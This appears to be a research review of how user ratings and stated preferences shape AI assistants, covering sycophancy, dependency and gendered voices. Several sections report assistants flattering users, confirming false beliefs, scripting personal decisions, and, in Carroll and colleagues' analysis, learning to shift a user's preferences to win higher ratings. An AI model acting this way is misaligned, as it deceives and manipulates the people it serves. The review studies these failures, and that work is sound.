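Personal information may be more useful where tastes differ more or where researchers have more choices per person. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then showed each reader 100 pairs of short literary extracts and had them choose one from each pair. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ones with 75.8% accuracy, and about 15 choices were enough for roughly 70%. Both figures are probably somewhat high because the researchers used the test choices to select the best version of each model.

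The readers' stated tastes contained some relevant information, but a model that also used them did not reliably outperform one trained only on the reader's choices. However, the survey asked about qualities like gripping plots and rich characters, and the extracts were only 150 words long, so a reader who cares about plot had little chance to show it.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested statements more fairly by putting money at stake. Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults make 13 choices, each between two lotteries with different prizes and odds. With those choices still in view, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They had a reason to write carefully, because their bonus payments depended partly on what the agents chose. Participants then made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5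 each participant's earlier choices and another copy the participant's instructions, and counted how often each copy predicted the new choices.

The agent with past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with instructions 71%. An agent with no information about the person was right 65% of the time, because some lotteries are plainly better than others. Instructions therefore added 6 percentage points and past choices added 9. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems, but not if they came from easy ones, which most people answer alike.

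Past choices had an advantage mainly among people whose decisions are hard to sum up in a rule. Some of the lotteries tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which someone chooses a certain prize over a larger one that is likely but not certain, then switches to the larger prize when the chances of both are reduced in the same proportion. Among people who showed none of the four such patterns that Ellis and Huang looked for, the two agents did about equally well. Among those who showed all four, the agent given past choices did better by about 7 points.

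Participants couldn't tell which method suited them. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistake was in what they expected. A settings page that lets users choose between "follow my instructions" and "learn from my choices" would give them control, but many would pick the less accurate option.

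The choice of AI model also matters. When an agent had both sources and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Two companies using different models could collect the same information from Ana and give her different results.

### Three reasons for the gap

People may not know what drives their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their judgements with plausible theories rather than by observing the real causes. The PRISM results partly fit this account. The reasons participants gave for a choice closely matched the qualities they said they saw in the reply, but had little connection with its measurable features. Someone may know that a reply struck her as informative without knowing that its length made it seem so. If people can't identify what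 influenced them, a more carefully worded survey won't solve the problem. A developer would do better to study choices directly, and could show the user any pattern it finds and ask whether she wants the assistant to follow it.

Ellis and Huang favour another possible explanation, that participants worded their instructions poorly. When Claude wrote instructions from each person's first 13 choices, an agent using them was right 73% of the time, about as often as an agent given the choices themselves. This shows that written instructions can carry the information. But Claude got that information from the choices, so the result does not show that participants knew their own preferences and failed to express them. They may instead have written vague instructions because they had never noticed the patterns in their choices. In either case, an assistant could draft an instruction from a few choices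 and let the user correct it. The quality of the draft matters, because instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own.

The third explanation is that what users say they want and what they choose concern different things. Chen and colleagues' results support this most directly, since the same stated priorities looked almost useless or moderately informative depending on what they were compared with. The remedy is to ask users about the property the system will change. A company that wants to set reply length should ask about length. If it asks about "helpfulness" instead, it should check the answers against what users perceive as helpful before calling them unreliable.

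Existing data can't fully separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would ask people for both abstract priorities and concrete preferences on the same dimensions, then vary those dimensions in the replies they rate. Acceptability is a reason to keep asking people, regardless of how accurate their answers are. Participants in PRISM-X rated personalisation based on their own statements and ratings at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, against 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

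### When a choice is the wrong standard

All these studies judge statements by how well they predict choices or ratings, so when the two conflict, they treat the statement as the error. That is reasonable for lotteries whose odds and prizes are shown, but less reasonable when the person meant her statement to restrain her choices. For example, if Ana writes "don't flatter me" and then gives flattering replies a thumbs-up, a model will predict her next rating better if it ignores her instruction.

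Users in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies. An AI grader scored the models' replies for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a rating about 2.2 points higher, after adjusting for length and other traits. The models trained on ratings scored about half a point higher on the sycophancy scale than the others. People may later regret favoring such replies, but a rating given within minutes can't show whether they do.

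Poor options also limit what a considered choice can show. The original PRISM study instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer, and 13% of the replies that Chen and colleagues analysed broke off mid-sentence. Picking the longest of four such replies is poor evidence that someone wants a full page. Behaviour that people don't think of as a choice is even harder to interpret. In PRISM-X, the model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. A company that treats time spent with an assistant as a revealed preference would often be wrong about which assistant its users prefer.

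## Approval in the moment and judgement later

A careful, sincere and stable rating can still be a poor guide, because people usually give it before they know how the reply will turn out. When Ana gives a thumbs-up to a reply that praises her business plan, she is partly predicting that the plan will work. She could give the same rating every day for a month and find out she was wrong only when customers don't come.

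A user's prediction also depends on what the assistant has told her. Replies that raise her hopes get higher ratings whether or not the hopes are justified. A developer who trains on those ratings rewards both good advice and false encouragement, and false encouragement is often easier to produce.

### Why agreeable replies win approval

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which had made the model more flattering. OpenAI still considers users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, and thinks this probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

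It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people consult either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about conflicts with others. In both the hypothetical and live-chat versions, people rated the sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The sycophantic model also left them more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Some of them may have had good reason not to make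 peace, but we can't tell which ones from their ratings.

More sycophancy does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One was to put accuracy before agreement, two were to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% with its ordinary behaviour and 8.7% when instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

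About 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and about 200 others got feedback from one of them on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference.

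Naveed and Fain contrast these ratings with an international survey by Coelho and Hale, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy figures come from separate benchmark questions, and whether a four-day week should be standard is a matter of opinion. Participants may have disliked the objective version's manner, and might have rated a warmer but equally accurate model higher. They also gained little from its candour by the study's measures, since the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

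### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers worked mainly from summaries that concealed users' identities. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", by which they mean a risk that the conversation will distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. It takes three forms:

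- Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant may lead someone to believe something false. It might confirm a user's suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her. The assistant usually does this by endorsing what the user already believes, and seldom by making things up.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands over a moral question, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
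- Action distortion potential arises when a user lets the assistant make or script a personal decision, such as a break-up message that she sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

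A separate sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so it does not arise merely because people rate conversations about their relationships more generously than conversations about code.

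The ratings diverged once there were signs that a user had actually been affected. The share of thumbs-ups was again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not really theirs. Many in the second group said they regretted what they had done. Some had sent a former partner or a relative messages written by the assistant, and then complained that the words did not sound like them.

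This contrast probably reflects whether users had found out that something went wrong. Someone who sends a scripted message and gets an angry answer knows that it went badly, but someone who has come to believe in a plot against her may never learn that she was mistaken. Most of the users who acted on false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. Part of the contrast comes from the method, because Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give low ratings. The thumbs ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant.

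Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may also reflect some people's wish to defer. Adults sometimes choose to let someone else lead, and the researchers do not regard deference as harmful in itself. A user's thumbs-up for help with wording a difficult message was accurate if she is still glad of the help a month later, but not if she decides that she should have trusted her own intuition. Both kinds of user are probably in the data, but the ratings cannot show the proportions, because people seldom go back to an old conversation to report how things turned out.

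Training does not necessarily reproduce the full bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected those that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The reward model gave disempowering replies less of an advantage than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not penalise them either.

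### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the drive to seek it again "wanting". A single rating does not distinguish the two. They usually go together, but they can diverge over a month of daily use, as when someone checks her phone more and more while enjoying it less.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this happens with AI assistants. They found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that made the model more "relationship-seeking", meaning more inclined to joke, claim feelings, confide in the user and show interest in her. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting this direction in measured amounts. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five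 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average difference, warmer minus colder | Change over four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The warmer models' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
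| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for the warmer ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for the warmer ones |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and the end |

Participants liked the warmer models much more at first, but the gap narrowed as they came to like the warm models less and the cold ones more. A company that compared the two only in a first session would have measured an advantage for the warm models nearly three times as large as the one at session twenty. The gap shrank by about 0.36 points per session, and at that rate it would have closed after about eleven more sessions, but the trial did not run long enough to test this.

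Wanting increased while enjoyment and the sense of being understood declined. Participants became sadder at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Most of this increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be an ordinary reaction to an ending. To test behaviour, the researchers also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their model. After a month, 44% of participants did so, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had had only one conversation. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants were not randomly divided between the two trials. The warmer models, taken together, also did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

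About 23% of participants came to want their model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. That label is strong for two trends in self-reports, and the pattern was also common among people with cold models. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. Together with their odds ratio, this implies rates of roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. For people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, they estimate one additional case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold model.

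Growing attachment is a concern because people do not appear to be better off for it. The warmer models had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection, and the estimates were precise enough to make a benefit of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. Participants who discussed emotional topics enjoyed their conversations more at the start than those who discussed politics, but ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health.

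Suppose Ana opens her assistant every evening and enjoys it a little less each week. The company would see this in her ratings but not in how often she visits. To learn whether the habit does her any good, the company would have to ask about something other than the assistant, such as her mood or her friendships.

Engagement peaked at a moderate level of warmth, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy did not increase approval. Training on approval may therefore produce models well short of the extremes. This is only partly reassuring, because attachment and the wish for more AI companionship peaked at the same setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that setting.

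### When the assistant changes what the user wants

A single conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's wish for future companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations increased it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a similar shift among 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks. Participants remained more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those with a sycophantic model than among those with a neutral one. The effect was small and seemed to come from feeling understood and enjoying the conversations. There was no sign that people had become more certain of their views.

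If a product changes what its users want, their later satisfaction is partly a result of that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It models each person as having a reward function, which describes how she would score any outcome, and the assistant's actions can change that function.

An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an assistant can be either candid or effusive with Ana for two months. At first, she scores candid replies 6 out of 10 and effusive ones 3. A month of candid replies wouldn't change her scores, but after a month of effusive replies she would score effusive ones 10 and candid ones 2.

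| Whose scores count | Candid for two months | Effusive for two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana as she was at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Ana as she is in each month | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A system trained to maximise the total of her ratings as she gives them will choose effusive replies, which score 13 to 12 overall, even though she dislikes them at first. Nobody has to intend this, because training selects for the higher total.

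A stronger initial dislike only delays the result. If Ana had scored effusive replies 0 at the start, they would pull ahead in the third month, by 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a person can have one of two reward functions and the change is permanent. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best they would otherwise have given, any system that plans far enough ahead will earn higher ratings overall by influencing them.

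Making a system plan less far ahead is not a reliable solution. A system that considered only the first month would give Ana candid replies. But a short horizon also encourages clickbait, which reduces users' trust over time even though it gets their attention immediately. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

Another option is to count only Ana's original preferences, which would protect her from this kind of influence but also prevent changes she might welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them and keep him from questioning them, as he otherwise would. Counting only Ana's final preferences has the opposite problem, because any influence would then be acceptable if it left her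 satisfied.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which version of Ana should count. The same table could describe someone who dislikes running, is coaxed into it for a month and comes to love it, and many people would then favour the second column. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious would allow the assistant to act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as happy with its conduct as with its doing nothing. In one of their examples, an assistant can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change, and this rule would forbid it from acting at all. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often succeed in helping friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to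 do it.

### Asking later

The simplest remedy for premature ratings is to ask again once people know more. After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it would revise how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, repeating a question about engagement after twenty sessions produced a noticeably different answer.

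Delayed feedback, however, takes time to collect and is hard to attribute to particular replies. If Ana's business fails after six months and two hundred replies, she can't say which replies misled her. People who gave up on the assistant in the meantime may not give feedback at all.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. They trained shopping assistants in four steps:

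1. The assistant answers questions about products whose features the shopper can't see.
2. The shopper, played by another AI model, decides whether to buy.
3. A model works out what happens next, for instance whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed. It can do this without seeing what the assistant claimed.
4. An evaluator, also an AI model, learns the outcome and only then judges which of two assistants gave the better service.

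The third step is what removes the reward for false hope. Let U(s) be the value to the shopper of a possible state of the world s. A rating given before the outcome is based on

Σ b(s) × U(s)

where b(s) is the probability she gives to s after talking to the assistant. A rating given with simulated hindsight is based on

Σ P(s) × U(s)

where P(s) is the simulator's probability. The assistant can influence b by what it says, but not P.

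Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying the right set would be worth 1 to her, buying nothing 0 and buying the wrong set −1. An assistant falsely claims that one set is 8K, and she is 90% sure that it is right. Before delivery she values the advice at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, whereas honest advice would have been worth 0. An accurate simulator scores the false claim at −1. Even a simulator that wrongly reports an 8K set 20% of the time scores the claim at −0.6 on average, which is still below the 0 for honest advice, and a more persuasive lie would not improve that score. But if the simulator were wrong more than half the time about certain products, the assistant could learn to recommend those.

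Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people, with half using each model. Participants received a product requirement, asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
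| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no meaningful difference between an assistant that usually left people worse off and one that usually helped them. First ratings had no detectable correlation with the value of people's decisions for the model trained on immediate feedback, but they did correlate for the other model. Ratings given in the moment were more informative when the assistant was more honest, so a developer who improves the advice may also be able to rely more on ordinary ratings.

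The experiment suits the method unusually well because each shopper had one clear requirement, and a single fact determined whether the purchase met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. The models were small and are now old, and all the feedback used in training came from an AI judge. Training on shopping also improved truthfulness on unrelated tests, but a measure of sycophancy fell only from 68.5% for the original model to 66.7%.

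### How later judgements go wrong

Later judgements can be distorted too. If Ana's plan is sound but fails because her landlord sells the building, she may blame the advice. She might also defend a poor decision because she has already put her savings into it. People in the choice-blindness experiments readily justified choices they had not made. Waiting also does not help people who never discover their mistake, such as the Claude users who went on believing in conspiracies that the assistant had endorsed.

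A deeper objection, from Carroll and colleagues, is that ordinary training on human feedback already resembles judgement by the final self, because people compare replies after reading them, when the replies could already have persuaded or flattered them. Delaying the judgement further lets more facts emerge but also leaves more time for the person to be influenced.

Simulated hindsight accounts for a user's mistaken beliefs but not for changes in her preferences. Liang and colleagues assume that her preferences stay fixed while her beliefs are corrected, which is reasonable for a shopper who needs an 8K screen both before and after she buys, but not for Ana in the two-month example. Even a simulator that predicted Ana's final satisfaction perfectly would score effusive replies at 20 and candid ones at 12, and training on those scores would teach the assistant to flatter her.

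A developer therefore needs different evidence for each problem. Later ratings are useful when the user can discover that she was wrong about a fact, such as whether a product works. When the assistant may have changed her tastes, the developer can compare her later views with those she gave before using it, and with those of similar people assigned to a different version. Kirk and colleagues' trial allowed both comparisons and also measured health, which does not depend on what people think of the assistant. These comparisons can show that an emotionally engaging persona changed someone, but not whether she consented to it.

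## Preferences about gendered voices, personas and text

Telling a company whether an assistant should sound like a woman is more awkward for users than telling it how long replies should be, because the answer may seem to reveal something about them. The same is true of other gendered content, meaning voices, personas or text that present the assistant as a man or woman, or that treat people according to gender stereotypes.

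Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that look good to others or to oneself. Researchers can often guess its direction. For example, people tend to overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink. The direction is harder to guess when the question is about an assistant's gender, because respondents disagree about which answer looks good. One man may hide that he likes female assistants for fear of sounding sexist, while another may say he likes them when he doesn't, because he thinks it shows a warm attitude to women or because he assumes that everyone says so.

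Suppose a share p of people like female voices, a share h of them hide it, and a share c of everyone else claims to like them. A survey will then find support of

p(1 − h) + c(1 − p)

If p is 60%, h is 20% and c is 10%, the survey result is 52%. If h is 10% and c is 30% instead, the result is 66%. If h is 25% and c is 37.5%, the errors cancel out and the result is exactly 60%, although 30% of respondents answered falsely. That result would not mislead a company choosing a default, but if the company set each respondent's voice by their own answer, it would get 30% of them wrong.

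### Stated and implicit preferences

To get round this problem, some researchers compare what people say with an implicit measure, which infers an attitude without asking about it. *Does social desirability bias favor humans* (Mitchell, Ho and colleagues, 2011) did this for synthesised speech. According to *Alexa, Siri, Cortana*, IUPUI's account of the research, women and men both said they preferred female voices, which they described as warmer. On the implicit measure, women also preferred female voices, but men showed no preference.

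The best-known measure of this kind is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In a version with voices, a person hears a mixture of voices and words and sorts each one as fast as she can with two keys. In one round, she presses the same key for female voices and pleasant words, and the other key for male voices and unpleasant words. In another round, male voices share a key with the pleasant words. A common way of scoring the test is

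score = (average time with male voices and pleasant words paired − average time with female voices and pleasant words paired) / standard deviation of her times

If the averages are 800 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 250, she scores 0.4, which counts as a preference for female voices.

The test is attractive because people find it harder to control their reaction times than their answers. *Auditory implicit association tests* describes a version in which people sorted speech by accent. The results showed a preference for European-American over African-American speakers that had not appeared in questionnaires.

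It is less clear that the score measures what someone wants. A person may quickly pair women with warmth because her culture does, regardless of her own views. *The Relationship of Personalized and Traditional IATs* (2011), a master's thesis, tested a version of the test modified to reduce the influence of such cultural associations. The preference may also have little to do with assistants. *Pro-female and anti-male biases are more influential than race and other factors* (Dolan, 2023) reports IAT data from nearly 6,000 people, who generally had more positive associations with women than with men. A woman who scores as preferring female voices might get the same result if the test used female names or faces instead.

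The men in Mitchell and colleagues' study may therefore have claimed a liking for female voices they did not have. They may also have sincerely found the female voices warmer when asked how they sounded, without generally associating female voices with pleasant things. Finding an effect in women but not in men also does not establish that the sexes differ, unless the researchers test that difference directly.

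The same ambiguity arises in research on the sexual double standard, the habit of judging women more harshly than men for the same sexual behaviour. In *An Investigation of the Implicit Endorsement of the Sexual Double Standard*, men endorsed it more than women did on a questionnaire, but the sexes did not differ on an implicit test. Women may have understated their agreement in order to look good. The paper's other explanation is that people judge their own sex more kindly when they answer openly.

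People can express different preferences when asked two ordinary questions about the same thing. PsyPost's *Students rate identical lectures differently based on professor's gender, researchers find* describes an experiment in which women gave written lectures similar ratings whether they believed the lecturer was a man or a woman, but clearly preferred men when asked whether they would take a full course with that lecturer. The researchers think the women may have suppressed a bias while rating the text. Alternatively, the women may have had other things in mind, since a course involves more than a text. Answers to "Which voice sounds better?" and "Which voice would you like to hear every day?" could differ in the same way.

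### Commercial surveys and Amazon's claim

Much of the evidence on voice assistants comes from market research, which rarely gives enough detail to check. In 2017, Radius Global Market Research surveyed 1,083 American adults aged 18 to 44. According to Mic's *People know female digital assistants are sexist*, 55% of men found a female voice more trustworthy, and 71% of women did not trust the male voice. Yet 46% of men thought that making every voice assistant female by default "sends the wrong message about women's place in society".

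Mic concludes that many respondents preferred female voices while believing that these voices put women in an old-fashioned light, but the published percentages do not establish this. Because 55% and 46% add up to 101%, the share of men who held both views could be anywhere from 1% to 46%. Holding both would not necessarily be a contradiction, since a man might trust a female voice and still object to a company choosing one for everybody. The survey's finding about trust is also a poor substitute for asking people what they want, and nearly a quarter of respondents could not tell whether they were hearing a man or a woman.

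Amazon has defended Alexa's female voice by saying that it tested male and female voices and that users preferred the female one, according to The Star's *Gender issue*. To evaluate this claim, one would need to know how many voices Amazon tested, how natural each one sounded, and who listened to them.

Voicebot's *What Consumers Want in Voice App Design* (2019) describes an attempt to check the claim by having 240 people rate voices from 1 to 5. Voicebot, a trade publication, ran the test with a marketplace for voice actors and a company that tests voice products.

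| Average rating | Female voice | Male voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 2.38 | 2.12 |
| Human | 3.82 | 3.90 |

Voicebot treats the 0.26-point lead of the synthetic female voice as support for Amazon. The lead appeared among both men and women and in all three age groups. However, each cell of the table represents a single recording, so the result may reflect those recordings more than gender. Listeners complained that the synthetic male voice was cold, distant and insincere, but a better synthetic male voice might not have sounded that way. They also disliked both synthetic voices. The gap between human and synthetic speech was about six times as large as the gap between the two synthetic voices, and the human male voice rated very slightly higher than the human female voice.

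Voicebot's *Alexa or Alex* (2018), a smaller commercial study, also reports that both men and women consciously preferred female voices, but it warns readers not to rely on its small sample of 105 people.

Academic findings on voice preferences are mixed. Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence*, cite an earlier experiment in which both sexes preferred male synthetic voices and found them more persuasive. De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Ambiguity*, summarise a survey of 1,010 people by Danielescu and colleagues. Between 23% and 36% of each group had no preference. Among the rest, men strongly favoured the masculine voice and women the feminine one, while non-binary people leaned towards a voice designed to sound non-binary. When preferences differ by gender like this, a company could report that its users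 preferred female voices simply because more women took part in its test.

### What defaults do to preferences

People may like female assistants because they are used to them. Voicebot suggests this as one explanation of its result, since American users in 2019 mostly heard Siri in its default female voice and Alexa had only a female voice. A default can also have an arbitrary origin. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, notes that early speech devices for disabled people, such as the Votrax Type'N'Talk, could not produce a female voice, so their users heard a male one whatever they preferred.

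Siri's history could help test whether familiarity shapes people's taste in voices. Voicebot's *Voice Preference by Sex of the Evaluator* (2019) quotes Dag Kittlaus, one of Siri's founders, who said that Siri's default voice was male in some countries and female in others, and that users could change it. If familiarity does shape taste, people in countries where Siri started out male should be more favourable to male assistants. That finding would not be conclusive, because Apple might have picked each default to suit local taste. The evidence would be stronger if preferences changed after a default did.

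In 2021, Apple stopped giving English-speaking users of Siri a female default and asked them to choose a voice when they set up a device. These choices are better evidence of preference than the number of people who keep a default, which shows only acceptance. But they still depend on the particular recordings, the order in which they appear, and a decade of female defaults, so a count of them would not show what people would have picked without that history.

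Choosing a voice also changes how people respond to it. People tend to be drawn to synthetic voices that resemble them, an effect psychologists call similarity attraction. *Can User Choice Alter Experimental Findings in Human-Computer Interaction* (2011) found that this effect disappeared once people had chosen a voice for themselves. The study attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which people can relieve by deciding that they like what they picked. If Ana chooses a female voice on the first day and rates it highly a month later, the rating is partly a result of having chosen it, so a company can't treat it as independent confirmation of her choice.

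### Preferences about manner

A survey that asks people to choose between a male and a female assistant can miss which qualities they are responding to. Moradbakhti and colleagues showed 282 people a video of an AI coach for personal banking. The coach had a male or female synthetic voice and either high or low agency, meaning the capacity to control its own actions. Participants reported how well the coach would satisfy three psychological needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness to others) and whether they intended to use it.

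Moradbakhti and colleagues found that neither the coach's voice nor its agency affected participants' feelings of competence or relatedness. Men, however, felt more autonomy with the low-agency female coach than with the high-agency one, and those who felt more autonomy were more inclined to use the coach. Women showed no such pattern. A man in this study might truthfully say he likes female assistants when he specifically likes those that leave him in charge. The study measured reactions to a video, so it does not show which coach men would pay to keep using.

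In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) observed people's behaviour as well as asking them questions. Forty people did shopping tasks with a mock smart speaker that had a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice. The speaker made mistakes and then either apologised or offered compensation. Men reacted more socially to the apologetic assistant when its voice was feminine than when it was masculine. They also interrupted more often than women did, whatever the voice. Apologies made the assistant seem warmer, whereas compensation made it seem more competent and left people more satisfied with how it handled the error. The differences between men and women need replication because the study spread few participants over many combinations.

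A larger study found that a gender label alone is enough to change behaviour. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) reports that more than 400 participants tended to exploit AI partners labelled female and distrust those labelled male, about as much as they did with human partners given the same labels. People may do this without having any view about what gender an AI should be, and asking about their preferences would not reveal it. Feminine personas also attract sexual comments and abuse, which raise questions of consent as well as taste.

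These findings matter for training because raters usually judge a reply as a whole. If men reward deference more when the assistant seems female, and the reward model has access to the persona, training could make female personas more deferential than male ones. No rater would have asked for that, and an analyst who looked at each persona's ratings separately might not notice it. The analyst would have to compare how much the same apology raises the ratings of a male and a female persona.

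### Gender-ambiguous voices

Some designers have tried to avoid choosing between a male and a female voice by using one that is hard to classify as either. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five studies with 3,684 adults in total. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their plans before collecting data. People heard narrators describe products, and they rated the products lower when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female.

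Participants were rating products, so they had less reason to worry about what their answers would reveal about their views on gender. The design therefore leaves less room for social desirability bias than asking about the voices directly, and it does not rely on reaction times. The results also show that a voice can affect how people judge what it describes. A company testing an assistant could mistake dislike of an unfamiliar voice for dislike of the advice.

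The ambiguous voices made people uneasy, and the best explanation was that they had rarely heard such voices. The paper concludes that more exposure can overcome the initial reaction. If that is right, a first-session test would underestimate the appeal of ambiguous voices, just as it overestimated the appeal of very warm assistants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. A similar trial with ambiguous voices would show how long the unease lasts in daily use, though the trial itself might change people's tastes.

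In a February 2025 study by De Cet and colleagues, non-binary people trusted gender-ambiguous voices less than men and women did and found them less human-like. They also felt more aversion to the voices than women did. The study included 222 people in Britain: 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people. Each heard six voices say the same sentence and rated them on seven-point scales for trustworthiness, appeal, comfort, human likeness and aversion.

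De Cet and colleagues suggest that non-binary listeners may have felt that the voices did not represent them or been more alert to flaws in the design. The study included no clearly male or female voices, so it does not show that non-binary people would prefer such voices. Differences between voices explained about 21% of the variation in trust, while the listener's gender explained about 2%.

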